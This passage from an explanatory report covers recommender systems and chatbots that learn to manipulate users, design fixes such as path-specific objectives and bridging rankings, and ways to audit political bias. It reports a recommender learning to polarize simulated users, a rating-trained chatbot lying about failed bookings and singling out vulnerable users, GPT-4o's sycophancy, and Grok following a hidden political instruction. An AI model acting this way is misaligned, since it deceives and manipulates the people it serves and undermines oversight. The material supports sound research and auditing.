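Short-sighted training can also miss damage that training over longer periods would detect. Suppose the user clicks on clickbait 80% of the time for three rounds, then loses trust and clicks on any item only 30% of the time. Always showing clickbait yields 4.5 clicks over ten rounds, compared with 6.0 from B, but a short-sighted system still starts with clickbait. According to the 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored training over longer periods.

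### Scoring by the tastes a user started with

A designer can keep the long horizon and change how the system scores later clicks. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, analyse this with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from the system's decision, through whatever it affects, to its reward. They prove that a diagram allows an incentive to control something, such as a user's opinions, exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision through it to the reward. An ordinary recommender has such a path:

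posts shown → user's opinions → clicks

Their remedy is to reward the clicks that a separate model predicts the original user would have made:

posts shown → predicted clicks ← model of the user's original opinions

The posts may still change the user's opinions, but no arrow leads from the changed opinions to the reward. In the ten-round example, A now scores 4.0 instead of 7.5, and the incentive is gone. For this to work, the model's predictions must not include the effects of earlier posts. Everitt and colleagues suggest training it to predict how many clicks each post would get if users saw it on its own. Their diagrams can show that an incentive is possible, but not how strong it is.

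The main drawback is that the model of the user's tastes goes out of date. Suppose a friend gets the user interested in A, and the user would now click on it 90% of the time. The system keeps showing B, which the user clicks on 60% of the time. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) raise this problem in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, using the example of someone who becomes interested in politics on their own. A designer could instead score clicks by the tastes the user would have had by now without the system. That allows for natural change, but someone has to estimate how the user would have developed in circumstances that never occurred.

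Scoring a system by its users' original tastes can also trap people in those tastes. If a user believes in conspiracy theories when they join, the system scores well by supplying more of them. If the user later loses interest, it can score well by drawing them back. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Derek, who longs to be a poet but would hate being one. An assistant scored by his original ambition would encourage him to become a poet and stay one, however unhappy he was. It would then have an incentive to change him, even though its score ignores his new preferences.

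The objection that some changes are welcome applies here too. Ashton and Franklin add that a recommender that prevents changes can leave people stuck with a taste they want to lose.

### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, generalise this idea. The designer first decides which parts of the world are "delicate", meaning that it is hard to say what they should be and easy to do harm by steering them. Political beliefs are one of their examples. The training then rewards the effects of an action except those that pass through the delicate part. For a feed, a designer might allow the system to earn users' loyalty but not to profit from changing their preferences:

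posts → loyalty to the app → later clicks (counted)

posts → preferences → later clicks (not counted)

To leave out the second path, the software calculates later clicks as if users' preferences had developed without its influence. Farquhar and colleagues offer three ways to set those preferences. The most principled is to simulate the user under a trusted default, such as random recommendations. The other two are to apply a rule for how preferences usually change and to hold preferences fixed.

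A robot fetching an ice cream before it melts illustrates the method. A person is blocking the short path beside a river. Ordinary training teaches the robot to push the person in, because the short path earns 10 points and the long way round earns 1. When the designers mark the person's position as delicate, the robot takes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, it takes the short path. Similarly, a feed could respond to a user's new taste without having had an incentive to create it. But it would respond in the same way if it had caused that taste by accident.

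In a simulation with ten kinds of users and ten kinds of articles, all three versions slowed the drift in users' preferences. They did not noticeably reduce accuracy, and added less than 15% to the training time. A company would find the method harder to use than in a simulation, because it requires knowing what a user would do after seeing A if their preferences had developed as though they had seen B. Nobody can observe both conditions in the same person, and for effects more than one step ahead, even a randomised experiment can't determine the answer without further assumptions.

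The method also relies on the delicate part being stable, meaning that influence the system wasn't rewarded for is unlikely to do harm. The simulated users were not stable. They grew more interested in whatever they saw, and even random recommendations changed them. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people are influenced from many directions and can think critically. The experiment on X gives some reason to doubt this, since turning on a feed ranked by predicted immediate reactions changed users' policy views within weeks.

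Choosing a better objective may not be enough. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives, including all those in the table above, and found that each either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious. The most cautious objective accepts a system only if every version of the user, before and after any change, would rate it at least as highly as having no system. In the ten-round example, if the user would see B by default, a system that always shows A fails because the original user would score it 4.0 and the default 6.0. If the possible versions of a user disagree enough, only a system that does nothing passes.

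### A recommender that learned to polarize

Kasirzadeh and Evans define user tampering as a recommender manipulating people's opinions to raise long-term engagement. They built a small simulation to test whether ordinary training would produce it. Each simulated user received 30 recommendations, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user, for example, began with a 40% chance of clicking on left-wing articles and a 10% chance of clicking on each of the other kinds. Seeing articles from the opposing side made users more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75%. The researchers based this rule on a 2018 experiment in which exposure to opposing views on social media increased polarization.

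The recommender's reward depended only on clicks. It learned to spend roughly the first quarter of the sequence identifying which side a user was on. During the second quarter, it mostly showed left-wing and right-wing users articles from the opposite side, which they rarely clicked on. It spent the second half showing them their own side's articles, which they now clicked on more often. It did not do this with the centrist user, whose tastes it could not usefully change. It used the same strategy on users who were not part of its training.

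A much simpler recommender earned similar rewards without a strategy of polarizing anyone. It chose sources at random for ten rounds and then kept to whichever had done best. Yet training led to the polarizing strategy each time the researchers repeated it. Removing the incentive might therefore reduce engagement only slightly, at least in a setting this simple.

The simulation can't show how often this happens in practice, because the researchers built in the effect that the recommender exploited. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr, 2022), a master's thesis, extends the idea to recommenders deliberately rewarded for manipulating simulated users. It does not claim that platforms do this.

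### Chatbots trained on users' ratings

A chatbot trained on its users' approval has a similar incentive, since it can earn approval by serving people well or by misleading them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The conversations covered personal problems, travel bookings, decisions about risky behaviour, and politics.

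Before this training, the model almost always behaved acceptably, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The model learned to tell users that failed bookings had succeeded. When users were considering something harmful, it left out the drawbacks, which made them more likely to do it. On politics, it learned to agree strongly with whatever view a question implied, however extreme. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also learned harmful behaviour. Most of these conversations had only one or two exchanges, so short-sighted training would not have prevented the harmful behaviour.

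In the conversations about personal problems, the researchers then made only 2% of users likely to reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their background information and encouraged them, while giving everyone else suitable advice. An average can hide an effect like this, because a shift of 1 SD in 2% of users moves the average by only 0.02 SD, well within the 0.05 SD limit in the draft effects statement. A reviewer who read 100 random conversations would have a 13% chance of seeing no vulnerable users.

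Adding ordinary safety examples improved the model's scores on standard safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings. In the booking task, the chatbot stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York.

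The study involved no real people and did not measure lasting changes of opinion. Williams and colleagues cite another 2024 study, by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human ratings led models to mislead real evaluators about whether their answers were correct.

A commercial example followed in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. The company later said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed this and other changes had weakened the training that kept flattery in check. The episode supports the concern about training on ratings but does not show that ChatGPT targeted vulnerable users or changed anyone's political views.

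### Evidence from systems in use

Large platforms have used the kind of training that can create this incentive. Kasirzadeh and Evans report that Facebook had begun to build reinforcement learning into its systems. YouTube has tested it on live recommendations, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that the changes affected watch time by less than 1%. These tests changed parts of the recommender rather than replacing it. They measured watch time but not users' tastes, so they neither confirm nor rule out that the training changes those tastes.

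In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that the extent of manipulative influence on preferences in practice "has yet to be measured". The X experiment did not measure it either. It found that a live feed changed opinions, but this is not evidence that training had rewarded the change, since a by-product of ranking would look the same to users.

Kasirzadeh and Evans give a definition that could separate the two. A recommender exploits user tampering if its recommendations differ from those it would have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on users' preferences. To test for this, a company could train its system twice on simulated users, once with tastes that respond to what they see and once with tastes that stay fixed. In the ten-round example, a long-term system would show A in the first case and B in the second. The comparison is only as good as the simulated users, but it doesn't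 require anyone to judge which tastes are better. An outsider would need access to the company's training software to run it.

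## Choosing what a feed rewards

A feed may change its users as a by-product even if it has no incentive to change them. A designer can address this directly by changing what the ranking score rewards, then testing how users' attitudes respond.

### What happens when a ranking rewards engagement

In *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026) built a small news site where each reader's choices changed the ranking for later readers. Participants saw ten articles about one event, from outlets across the political spectrum. They opened one and said whether they would like or share it on social media.

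A first round measured the ordinary habits of 432 people, who saw articles in random order. People slightly favoured articles near the top and preferred outlets from their own side. Those with extreme views said they would like or share about half of what they opened, compared with 30% to 40% for everyone else.

The main experiment, with 1,534 people, compared two rankings. One gave an article a point for each click and showed everyone the same list. The other added 100 points for each like or share, and kept separate lists for left-wing, centrist and right-wing readers. This bonus gives more weight to people who react often. If a group opens 100 articles and likes or shares 50 of them, it adds 100 + 50 × 100 = 5,100 points, while a group that likes or shares 35 adds 3,600. Without the bonus, each group would add 100.

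With the second ranking, left-wing and right-wing readers clicked about 20% more on extreme articles from their own side, and 15% to 20% less on centrist ones. Extreme-right articles rose from an average position of 7.7 out of ten on the shared list to 3.2 on the right-wing readers' own list.

The experiment changed the bonus and the separate lists together, so it can't show how much each contributed. In simulations that varied them one at a time, separate lists widened the gap between left-wing and right-wing reading more than the bonus did. D'Ignazi and colleagues measured what people read but did not test whether it changed their opinions.

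### Ranking by approval across a divide

Bridging-based ranking favours items approved by people who usually disagree. In *Bridging Systems*, Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) define the goal of this ranking as greater mutual understanding and trust across divides. They call approval from both sides "diverse approval" and treat it as one sign that a post serves that goal.

*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), a study of Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, writes a(s, G) for the share of group G that agrees with statement s. A simple bridging score is the lowest such share:

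score(s) = the smallest a(s, G) across all groups G

Suppose two opposed groups read two posts.

| | Approval in group 1 | Approval in group 2 | Bridging score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 60% | 50% | 50 |
| Post B | 90% | 10% | 10 |

Post A scores 50 and post B scores 10, so everyone sees post A first. A feed that shows people what similar users like would put post B first for group 1. A feed that counted all approvals together would also rank B first if group 1 made up more than about 57% of users. The bridging score does not depend on the groups' sizes, so the larger group cannot outvote the smaller one.

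A puppy video that 80% of each group likes would rank above both posts. Ovadya and Thorburn warn that such a ranking might mostly promote harmless, shallow material. It could also promote a prejudice that left and right share against some minority. A designer can keep out puppy videos by applying the score only to political posts, but excluding shared prejudices requires another rule.

X already uses a more elaborate version for Community Notes, the notes users write to add context to posts that may mislead. *Birdwatch* (2022), titled after the feature's original name, explains that the software places people on a continuous range of viewpoints based on their ratings, rather than sorting them into groups. A note scores well if people rate it as helpful more often than their viewpoints would predict.

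Approval from both sides may not produce understanding or trust. Ovadya and Thorburn cite a study in which one intervention reduced hostility between parties while increasing support for partisan violence. A company therefore has to measure several outcomes and decide what to do if they conflict.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

Software can also rank posts by their content, without waiting for anyone to approve of them. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 1,256 X users during the summer of the 2024 US election campaign. *Science* published the study in November 2025.

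Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their "For you" feed. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility towards the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. The researchers classed a post as hostile if it had at least four of them. At the start, such posts made up about a tenth of what participants saw.

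For the first three days, the extension changed nothing. Over the next seven days, it changed feeds in two experiments, each with its own control group. In the first, with 727 people, it moved hostile posts down. For example, a third-place post that had five of the features dropped 150 places, so few people scrolled far enough to see it. In the second, with 529 people, it inserted hostile posts that X had recommended to other participants with the same politics.

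| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Change in hostile posts seen | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, day after the experiment | +2.11 degrees | −2.48 degrees |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.15 to 4.06 | −4.79 to −0.17 |
| Anger while using the feed, out of 100 | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness while using the feed, out of 100 | −3.7 | +4.4 |

Both intervals for warmth come close to zero, so either result alone is fairly weak evidence. Together they are more convincing, because opposite changes to the feed moved feelings in opposite directions. The effects did not differ detectably between Democrats and Republicans. The changes in anger and sadness were gone by the final survey, and the researchers did not check whether the change in warmth lasted beyond the day after the experiment.

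Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent on X or in rates of liking and sharing. They acknowledge that a larger study might find small differences, which would matter to a company that earns money from users' attention.

### Five rankings on three platforms

A longer trial followed that autumn. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) compared five new rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit over six months. They chose two themselves and three from a competition among researchers. Of the 9,386 participants, 2,729 kept the platforms' normal rankings as a control group. All participants also used a browser extension, which worked only on desktop computers.

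- The "constructive" ranking moved up posts and comments that software rated highly for qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- The "constructive, less toxic" ranking did the same, but also moved down insults, attacks on identity and moral outrage.
- The "against stereotype" ranking replaced the most political fifth of the feed with surprising posts, such as a Democratic politician rejecting reparations for slavery.
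- The "diverse approval" ranking replaced political posts with others that a language model expected both parties' supporters to value. It scored each post by the lower of its two party ratings, as in the example of posts A and B.
- The "added news" ranking inserted stories from 95 reliable outlets with varied politics, up to 15% of the feed.

On average, the five rankings reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The index combines the feeling thermometer with questions about having friends in each party. The thermometer gap alone shrank by about 1.5 degrees, from an average of roughly 40, but that change narrowly missed being statistically significant at the 5% level. People seemed to feel slightly warmer towards the other party and slightly cooler towards their own, though neither change is clear on its own. A company hoping to increase goodwill might not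 want people to feel cooler towards their own party.

General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100. The researchers detected no change in wellbeing, knowledge of the news, empathy with the other party, support for partisan violence, or beliefs about how far the other party supports violence.

Users' experiences of the platforms got slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations on an index of whether they had recently made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, or seen something that upset them or seemed bad for the world.

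In the published averages, time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. Participants spent only about 5.6, 1.8 and 3.0 minutes a day on these sites, respectively, through the extension, so the rise on X was about 10%.

### What the average hides

Before the trial began, Stray and colleagues registered their plan to pool the results of the five rankings. Pooling made a small effect easier to detect and kept them from highlighting only the best ranking. But a company would introduce only one ranking, and the five had quite different effects. In the table, † marks results that pass the 5% threshold.

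| Ranking | Polarization (SD) | Positive experiences (SD) | Facebook (min/day) | X (min/day) | Reddit (min/day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constructive | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Constructive, less toxic | −0.042† | −0.016 | −0.37† | +0.48† | −0.22† |
| Against stereotype | −0.020 | −0.064† | −0.46† | +0.36† | −0.14 |
| Diverse approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51† | +0.01 |
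| Added news | −0.044† | −0.068† | −0.38† | +0.19 | −0.04 |

Only two rankings clearly reduced polarization. The one that added news also made users' experiences worse. The "constructive, less toxic" ranking, which moved toxic posts down, had no clear effect on users' experiences, so on these results it is the best candidate for a further trial.

Diverse approval had the smallest estimated effect on polarization, which is disappointing for the idea of ranking by the lower of two figures but doesn't refute it. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.046 to 0.024 SD, so the true effect could be as large as that of the two successful rankings. The ranking also relied on a language model's predictions of what an average Republican and an average Democrat would value, which the researchers had not systematically checked. Real approval from both sides might work better.

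The published averages for time also look wrong. They match, to within 0.001 minutes, the paper's figures elsewhere for the two "constructive" rankings combined. A simple average of all five rows in the table is about −0.29 minutes for Facebook, +0.13 for X and −0.12 for Reddit. The headline rise on X probably describes only those two rankings, and it obscures that diverse approval cut time on X by half a minute a day.

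Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a whole platform adopted such a ranking, because politicians and journalists would have a reason to write more constructively. That is plausible, but a trial that changes individual users' feeds cannot test it. Writers might also learn to produce what Ovadya and Thorburn call "bridging-bait", posts that score well without helping anyone understand the other side.

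The researchers did not register any survey outcomes that measured opinions on policy. A ranking that reduces hostility could also shift views on immigration or taxes. X's own algorithm shifted such views without changing affective polarization. An effects statement for a calmer feed would therefore need to set limits on changes in both affective polarization and policy views.

### Whether a calmer feed is also hidden influence

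A critic can object that all this replaces one hidden influence with another. In the study by Piccardi and colleagues, 74.2% of participants noticed no effect of the extension on their use of X, and the others guessed at changes it had not made. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, said of the reranking that "you can't notice anything" (*New research reveals algorithms' hidden political power*, Northeastern Global News). The experiment also showed that the same tool can make people more hostile, so a company could use it to secretly anger its users as well as to calm them.

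Jia stresses that her team moved posts down without removing any, because removal might raise concerns about censorship. But when users see 91% fewer posts of a certain kind, demotion differs little from removal. The ranking also demotes a larger share of the political posts that Republicans see, because the model classed 34% of political posts in their feeds as hostile, compared with 29% in Democrats' feeds. That gap may reflect a real difference or an error by the model.

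The experiment avoids this objection because participants agreed to take part before installing the extension and could leave at any time, unlike the people in Facebook's emotion experiment. The researchers told them only the essentials about the experiment's purpose, since knowing more might have changed their answers. A platform's ordinary users would not have given even this limited consent, and accepting general terms of service is a poor substitute for it.

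Disclosure is a better answer for a platform, since critics can test a published aim and score. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024), which proposes using bridging to choose corrections to misinformation, adds that the method applies the same concrete rule to all viewpoints and does not require the platform to exercise overt discretion. This is an advantage over a company's own list of hostile attitudes. But someone still has to decide which divide counts. A post that unites Democrats and Republicans may split renters and landlords, and a score based on party would not measure that split.

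Disclosure may not weaken the feed's influence, since warning people about a biased writing assistant did not weaken the assistant's influence. Disclosure also would not settle whether the feed manipulates people, because philosophers disagree about whether manipulation has to be hidden.

Defenders also reply that no way of ordering a feed is neutral. Piccardi and colleagues point out that platforms already intervene in people's feeds, and Ovadya and Thorburn note that the charge of manipulation might apply to any system that directs attention. But the fact that a feed needs some order does not justify any particular order.

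The remaining question is who may choose the feed's aim. Some people argue that conflict drives necessary social change, and that some groups do not deserve efforts to bridge divides with them. Ovadya and Thorburn would ideally leave the choice to the people affected, and suggest citizens' assemblies, in which randomly chosen members of the public deliberate with the help of facilitators. An assembly's approval could give a calming feed some legitimacy that a company's decision lacks, although users who disagreed would still get the feed.

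### Where platforms use bridging

Companies have mostly used bridging outside their main feeds, and X's Community Notes is the best-known example. According to *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024), Meta began using "diverse engagement" to rank comments in 2021. In its internal experiments, favouring comments with positive reactions from varied users had reduced polarizing content and views of bullying content. The paper also describes a bridging-based algorithm that selects notes on videos.

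X has also tried applying the idea to ordinary posts. In June 2025, Axios' *X piloting new program to elevate content users agree on* reported that selected Community Notes contributors would rate posts that had drawn early likes. Their ratings would help develop an open-source algorithm for finding posts that people with different views like. According to Social Media Today, X said the ratings would not affect a post's reach, though they might later help to highlight such posts. In July the pilot still involved only a small, random group of contributors, as The Express Tribune reported in *X introduces experiment using Community Notes to identify popular posts*. The code X published in August 2026 still scored posts by predicted likes, replies and other actions.

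## Auditing a system from outside

An audit is a test of a system's behaviour by someone who did not build it. Every user's feed is different, so an auditor first has to collect examples of feeds.

### Test accounts and real users' feeds

The cheapest way to audit a system from outside is to create accounts that imitate users. The auditor gives each account a history, for example by following ten conservative politicians, and records what the feed offers. If two accounts differ in only one detail, any consistent difference between their feeds must come from that detail. Even identical accounts see somewhat different posts, so the auditor has to measure this variation first. Suppose two identical accounts have 70 of their first 100 posts in common, while a left-leaning and a right-leaning account have 65 in common. The identical accounts differ in 30 posts and the political accounts in 35,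 so most of the difference between the political accounts' feeds would have appeared anyway.

Test accounts can mislead because they don't behave like people. The program running an account may watch every video to the end, and the account's history covers a few days, while a real user's may cover ten years. Test accounts can show that a feed could lead someone from fitness videos to conspiracy theories, but not how many people it leads there.

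Donated feeds come from real users, who send the auditor screenshots or a copy of their history. They include the effects of years of use, but volunteers may be more interested in politics than the average user, and friends whose posts appear in a donated feed have not agreed to share them. A donated feed also can't show what caused its contents. If it is full of conservative posts, the user may just follow conservatives. The auditor needs a comparison, such as the same person's chronological feed at the same moment. In the 2023 experiment on X, a browser extension recorded that feed.

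Browser extensions collect feeds automatically, but usually only on a computer. Piccardi and colleagues, who used one to move hostile posts on X, had to ask participants to use X only through its website. Their extension worked in two browsers and made the feed take about three seconds longer to open. It could intercept only the posts X sent, so, like other extensions, it revealed little about the posts the ranking rejected.

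### Company data and published code

Companies hold records that outsiders lack. They sometimes open these to researchers, and some laws also give researchers a right to data. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* describes a pilot in which groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each studied roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026 with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, or its coding tool. The groups chose their own research questions. Claude answered the questions about each conversation, and the researchers received counts and short descriptions of similar answers.

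Anthropic explains in its description of the method that the software dropped any group of answers that came from too few conversations or accounts. This protects users' privacy, but it could hide a problem that affects only a few people. Claude was also labelling its own conversations, so it might miss a slant in them that it shares. When Meta opened its data in 2020, the independent observer complained that the company had too much say over the agenda.

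Published ranking code shows the rules a company has written down. X's code, for example, shows how much a predicted reply counts in ranking a post, but not which politicians benefit, because that depends on a trained model's predictions for each user. To reproduce users' feeds, an auditor would need their histories and the full pool of posts, which the release does not include.

X was still changing its published weights in December 2026, so the code is fairly current, and auditors have to record which version they examined. Outsiders can't confirm that X runs exactly the code it publishes, although they can check the parts that leave visible traces. For example, an extension can look for the box of suggested accounts that the August code puts in the feed. If the box is missing, there is reason to doubt that X runs the published code, though finding it would be little evidence about the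 hidden rules.

### Asking a chatbot the same questions again

A chatbot is easier to audit than a feed because the auditor can ask it anything and keep the answers. For example, the auditor can ask the same questions every week, worded the same way, and score the answers by the same rules. The auditor doesn't have to decide what a neutral answer would be, because the aim is only to detect change.

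Chatbots vary their answers, so a few from each week are not enough. Suppose half the answers about rent control lean in favour of it, and the auditor wants to detect a rise to 60%. With the usual 5% threshold and an 80% chance of detecting a real change, the number needed is

answers in each period = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) ÷ (0.6 − 0.5)² = 7.84 × 0.49 ÷ 0.01 ≈ 385

The auditor therefore needs about 385 answers before the change and 385 after it. Detecting a rise to 55% would take about 1,560 answers each time.

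An auditor could ask the same 77 questions five times each in every test. Differences between the questions would then largely cancel out when tests are compared, so 385 answers should be enough to detect an average change on those questions. The questions may not represent the thousands of others people ask. An auditor who tests weekly at the 5% threshold should expect two or three false alarms a year. Repeating each test that raises an alarm with fresh answers, and reporting only changes that appear twice, would cut this to about one false report in eight years.

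A real change in a chatbot's answers may still have an innocent cause, such as a new model or recent news articles found through web search. Asking several companies' chatbots the same questions helps distinguish the effect of news from that of a secret instruction, because news is likely to affect all of them, while a secret instruction affects one.

Another method uses matched prompts, which make the same request for opposing sides. The auditor might ask for a persuasive essay in favour of the Republican Party's healthcare policy, then for one in favour of the Democrats', and compare the quality of the two. This can reveal unequal treatment without earlier answers to compare against.

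For both methods, the auditor has to test the product people use. A chatbot's app usually adds a system prompt, a set of instructions the model receives before every conversation. Testing the same model through an API, a separate connection for programmers, is convenient but may leave those instructions out.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic test their own models

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), published in October of that year, describes a test with about 500 questions. It covers 100 topics, each with five questions that range from liberal and emotionally charged, through neutral, to conservative and emotionally charged. Another OpenAI model scores each answer from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased), looking for five faults:

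- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's political language
- presenting political opinions as the chatbot's own
- covering one side of a question that has several
- refusing to answer without good reason

OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for political bias than their predecessors, whose worst scores were 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3. The models showed little bias on neutral questions and a moderate amount on charged ones. Strongly charged liberal questions reduced their objectivity the most. The test left out answers that use web search, so it can't detect a slant in the choice of sources.

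OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. The share is this low partly because most responses have nothing to do with politics. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that 5.75% of American conversations with Claude are about politics. If the same share of ChatGPT responses were political, OpenAI's estimate would mean that up to 0.17% of those show signs of bias. That is still low, but the estimate relies on OpenAI's model to judge OpenAI's answers.

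Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025) describes a test that uses 1,350 pairs of matched prompts on 150 topics, including requests for essays, stories, jokes and analysis. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether both answers in a pair were similarly helpful, detailed and well supported. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% on this measure, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

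A model can pass a test of equal treatment by writing two equally one-sided essays on request, so the test doesn't measure whether each answer acknowledges opposing views. Opus 4.1 treated the two sides about equally in 95% of pairs but acknowledged opposing views in only 46% of its answers.

Using a model as the judge is a smaller problem than it might seem, but it still matters. Anthropic found that Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of individual pairs, while human judges in a similar test agreed on 85%, but two models can agree and both be wrong. The largest disagreement was over Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

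The test also covers mainly American politics, and it scores only one answer at a time, so it would miss a slant that develops over a long conversation. Anthropic has published the questions and scoring instructions, so outsiders can repeat the test, but any company can also train its models on the questions.

Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reported in April that newer Claude models scored 95% and 96% for even-handedness. It also said that three outside organisations were reviewing how Claude handles free expression, including political conversations. Anthropic's October report on the midterms gave 99% for three later models. *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), published by the machine-run site The Stochastic Parrot, notes that the Anthropic pages it checked did not give the number of prompt pairs, the judge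 or the margin of error for the 99% result. Without these details, readers cannot tell how much of the rise from 96% is real.

The site ran its own test on two of the three models. Judges from other companies passed 34 to 36 of 36 pairs, but with so few pairs the true rate could be from 82% to 100%. The site also repeated a few requests to OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. The model declined a request about an email to a Republican neighbour 7 times out of 10, and the Democratic version once. The difference is large, but it comes from a single pair.

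### What independent tests find

Independent tests in 2026 mostly found that chatbots lean left, including some that had scored well on Anthropic's test. In June, The Washington Post tested chatbots with more than two dozen questions that researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford had designed to resemble what people might ask them (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). Wulfsohn (2026) reported for Fox News, in *Most prominent AI chatbots have liberal bias, new study finds*, that the model behind ChatGPT gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one. Gemini gave arguments from both sides in 93% of its answers. Even Grok, which its owner, Elon Musk, markets as an alternative to liberal chatbots, cited left-leaning arguments more often than right-leaning ones on average.

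The test format may have exaggerated the lean. According to AInauten's summary, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026), the Post queried the models through APIs and limited answers to 30 words, which leaves little room for a second view. Gemini nearly always included one, so the limit can't fully explain the lean. But answers might differ in the ChatGPT app, which has a system prompt and allows longer answers.

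A test by the company Forum AI gave a different result for Grok. Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions about the news to four chatbots, and nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). When answers were biased, those of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left and Grok's mostly leaned right, according to News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). Both results for Grok could be correct, because the tests used different questions, and the Post counted arguments in all answers while Forum AI looked at the direction of those it had judged biased. Grok may also change more than its rivals. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* gave political quizzes to seven chatbots and found that they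 had changed little as politics in Washington shifted, with Grok the one notable exception.

Audits that ask about national issues may miss the answers that affect votes. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that conversations about elections or voting rose to more than 5% of American Claude conversations on Election Day, about ten times the share in late September. People were much more likely to ask for help deciding how to vote when the contest was obscure, such as a judicial race or a ballot measure. None of the question sets described here seems to concentrate on such contests. An auditor who wants to cover them has to write local questions and ask them in the last days of a campaign.

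### The dispute over an even-handed answer

Anthropic acknowledges that political bias has no agreed definition, and the tests above measure different things. A chatbot could write equally good essays for both parties and still take one side when a user asks a neutral question. Anthropic's main score would not detect this, but the Post's test might.

Giving both sides is not always fair. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* objects that some right-leaning positions in the Post's test conflict with scientific consensus or universal human rights. Only Gemini offered an argument for using the American military to conquer new territory, saying it could strengthen the economy. The Post counted this as more balanced, but many people would think it made the answer worse.

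Critics can also fault a chatbot for declining to choose. In *Claude Plays Dumb on Alaska's Two Sullivans Scheme Before IPO*, written for the conservative site NewsBusters, Ruiz (2026) asked Claude which was dirtier, a Democrat endorsing a Republican or Democrats reportedly recruiting a candidate with the same name as a sitting Republican senator. Claude gave no definitive answer, and Ruiz treated this as evasion. Fox News' *Conservatives say AI chatbots being weaponized* reports that other conservatives judge chatbots by the news outlets the chatbots rely on.

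An auditor can ask ordinary users whether a system's answers seem politically slanted. Harrison (2025) describes a Stanford study in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in chatbots' answers on contentious topics. Agreement across parties is better evidence of a slant than one party's complaint, although users may mistake an unwelcome fact for a slant.

*OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* (Edwards, 2025, Ars Technica) argues that OpenAI's paper isn't about the objectivity the company advertises. The article's headline describes a narrower aim. The criticism seems fair, since several of the five faults concern how a chatbot treats its user, and an answer could avoid them and still get the facts wrong. Auditors do better to publish separate results for equal treatment, coverage of both sides, accuracy and refusals than a single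 neutrality score, because readers who disagree about fairness can then use the results they care about.

### The Grok incident of May 2025

Outsiders have caught one chatbot following a hidden political instruction, and they did it without a formal audit. On May 14, 2025, Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into its replies to people on X. Velez and colleagues note that the conversations were about unrelated subjects such as baseball and sinus treatments. Users noticed because the statements had nothing to do with their questions, and the false claims continued for several hours, according to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*.

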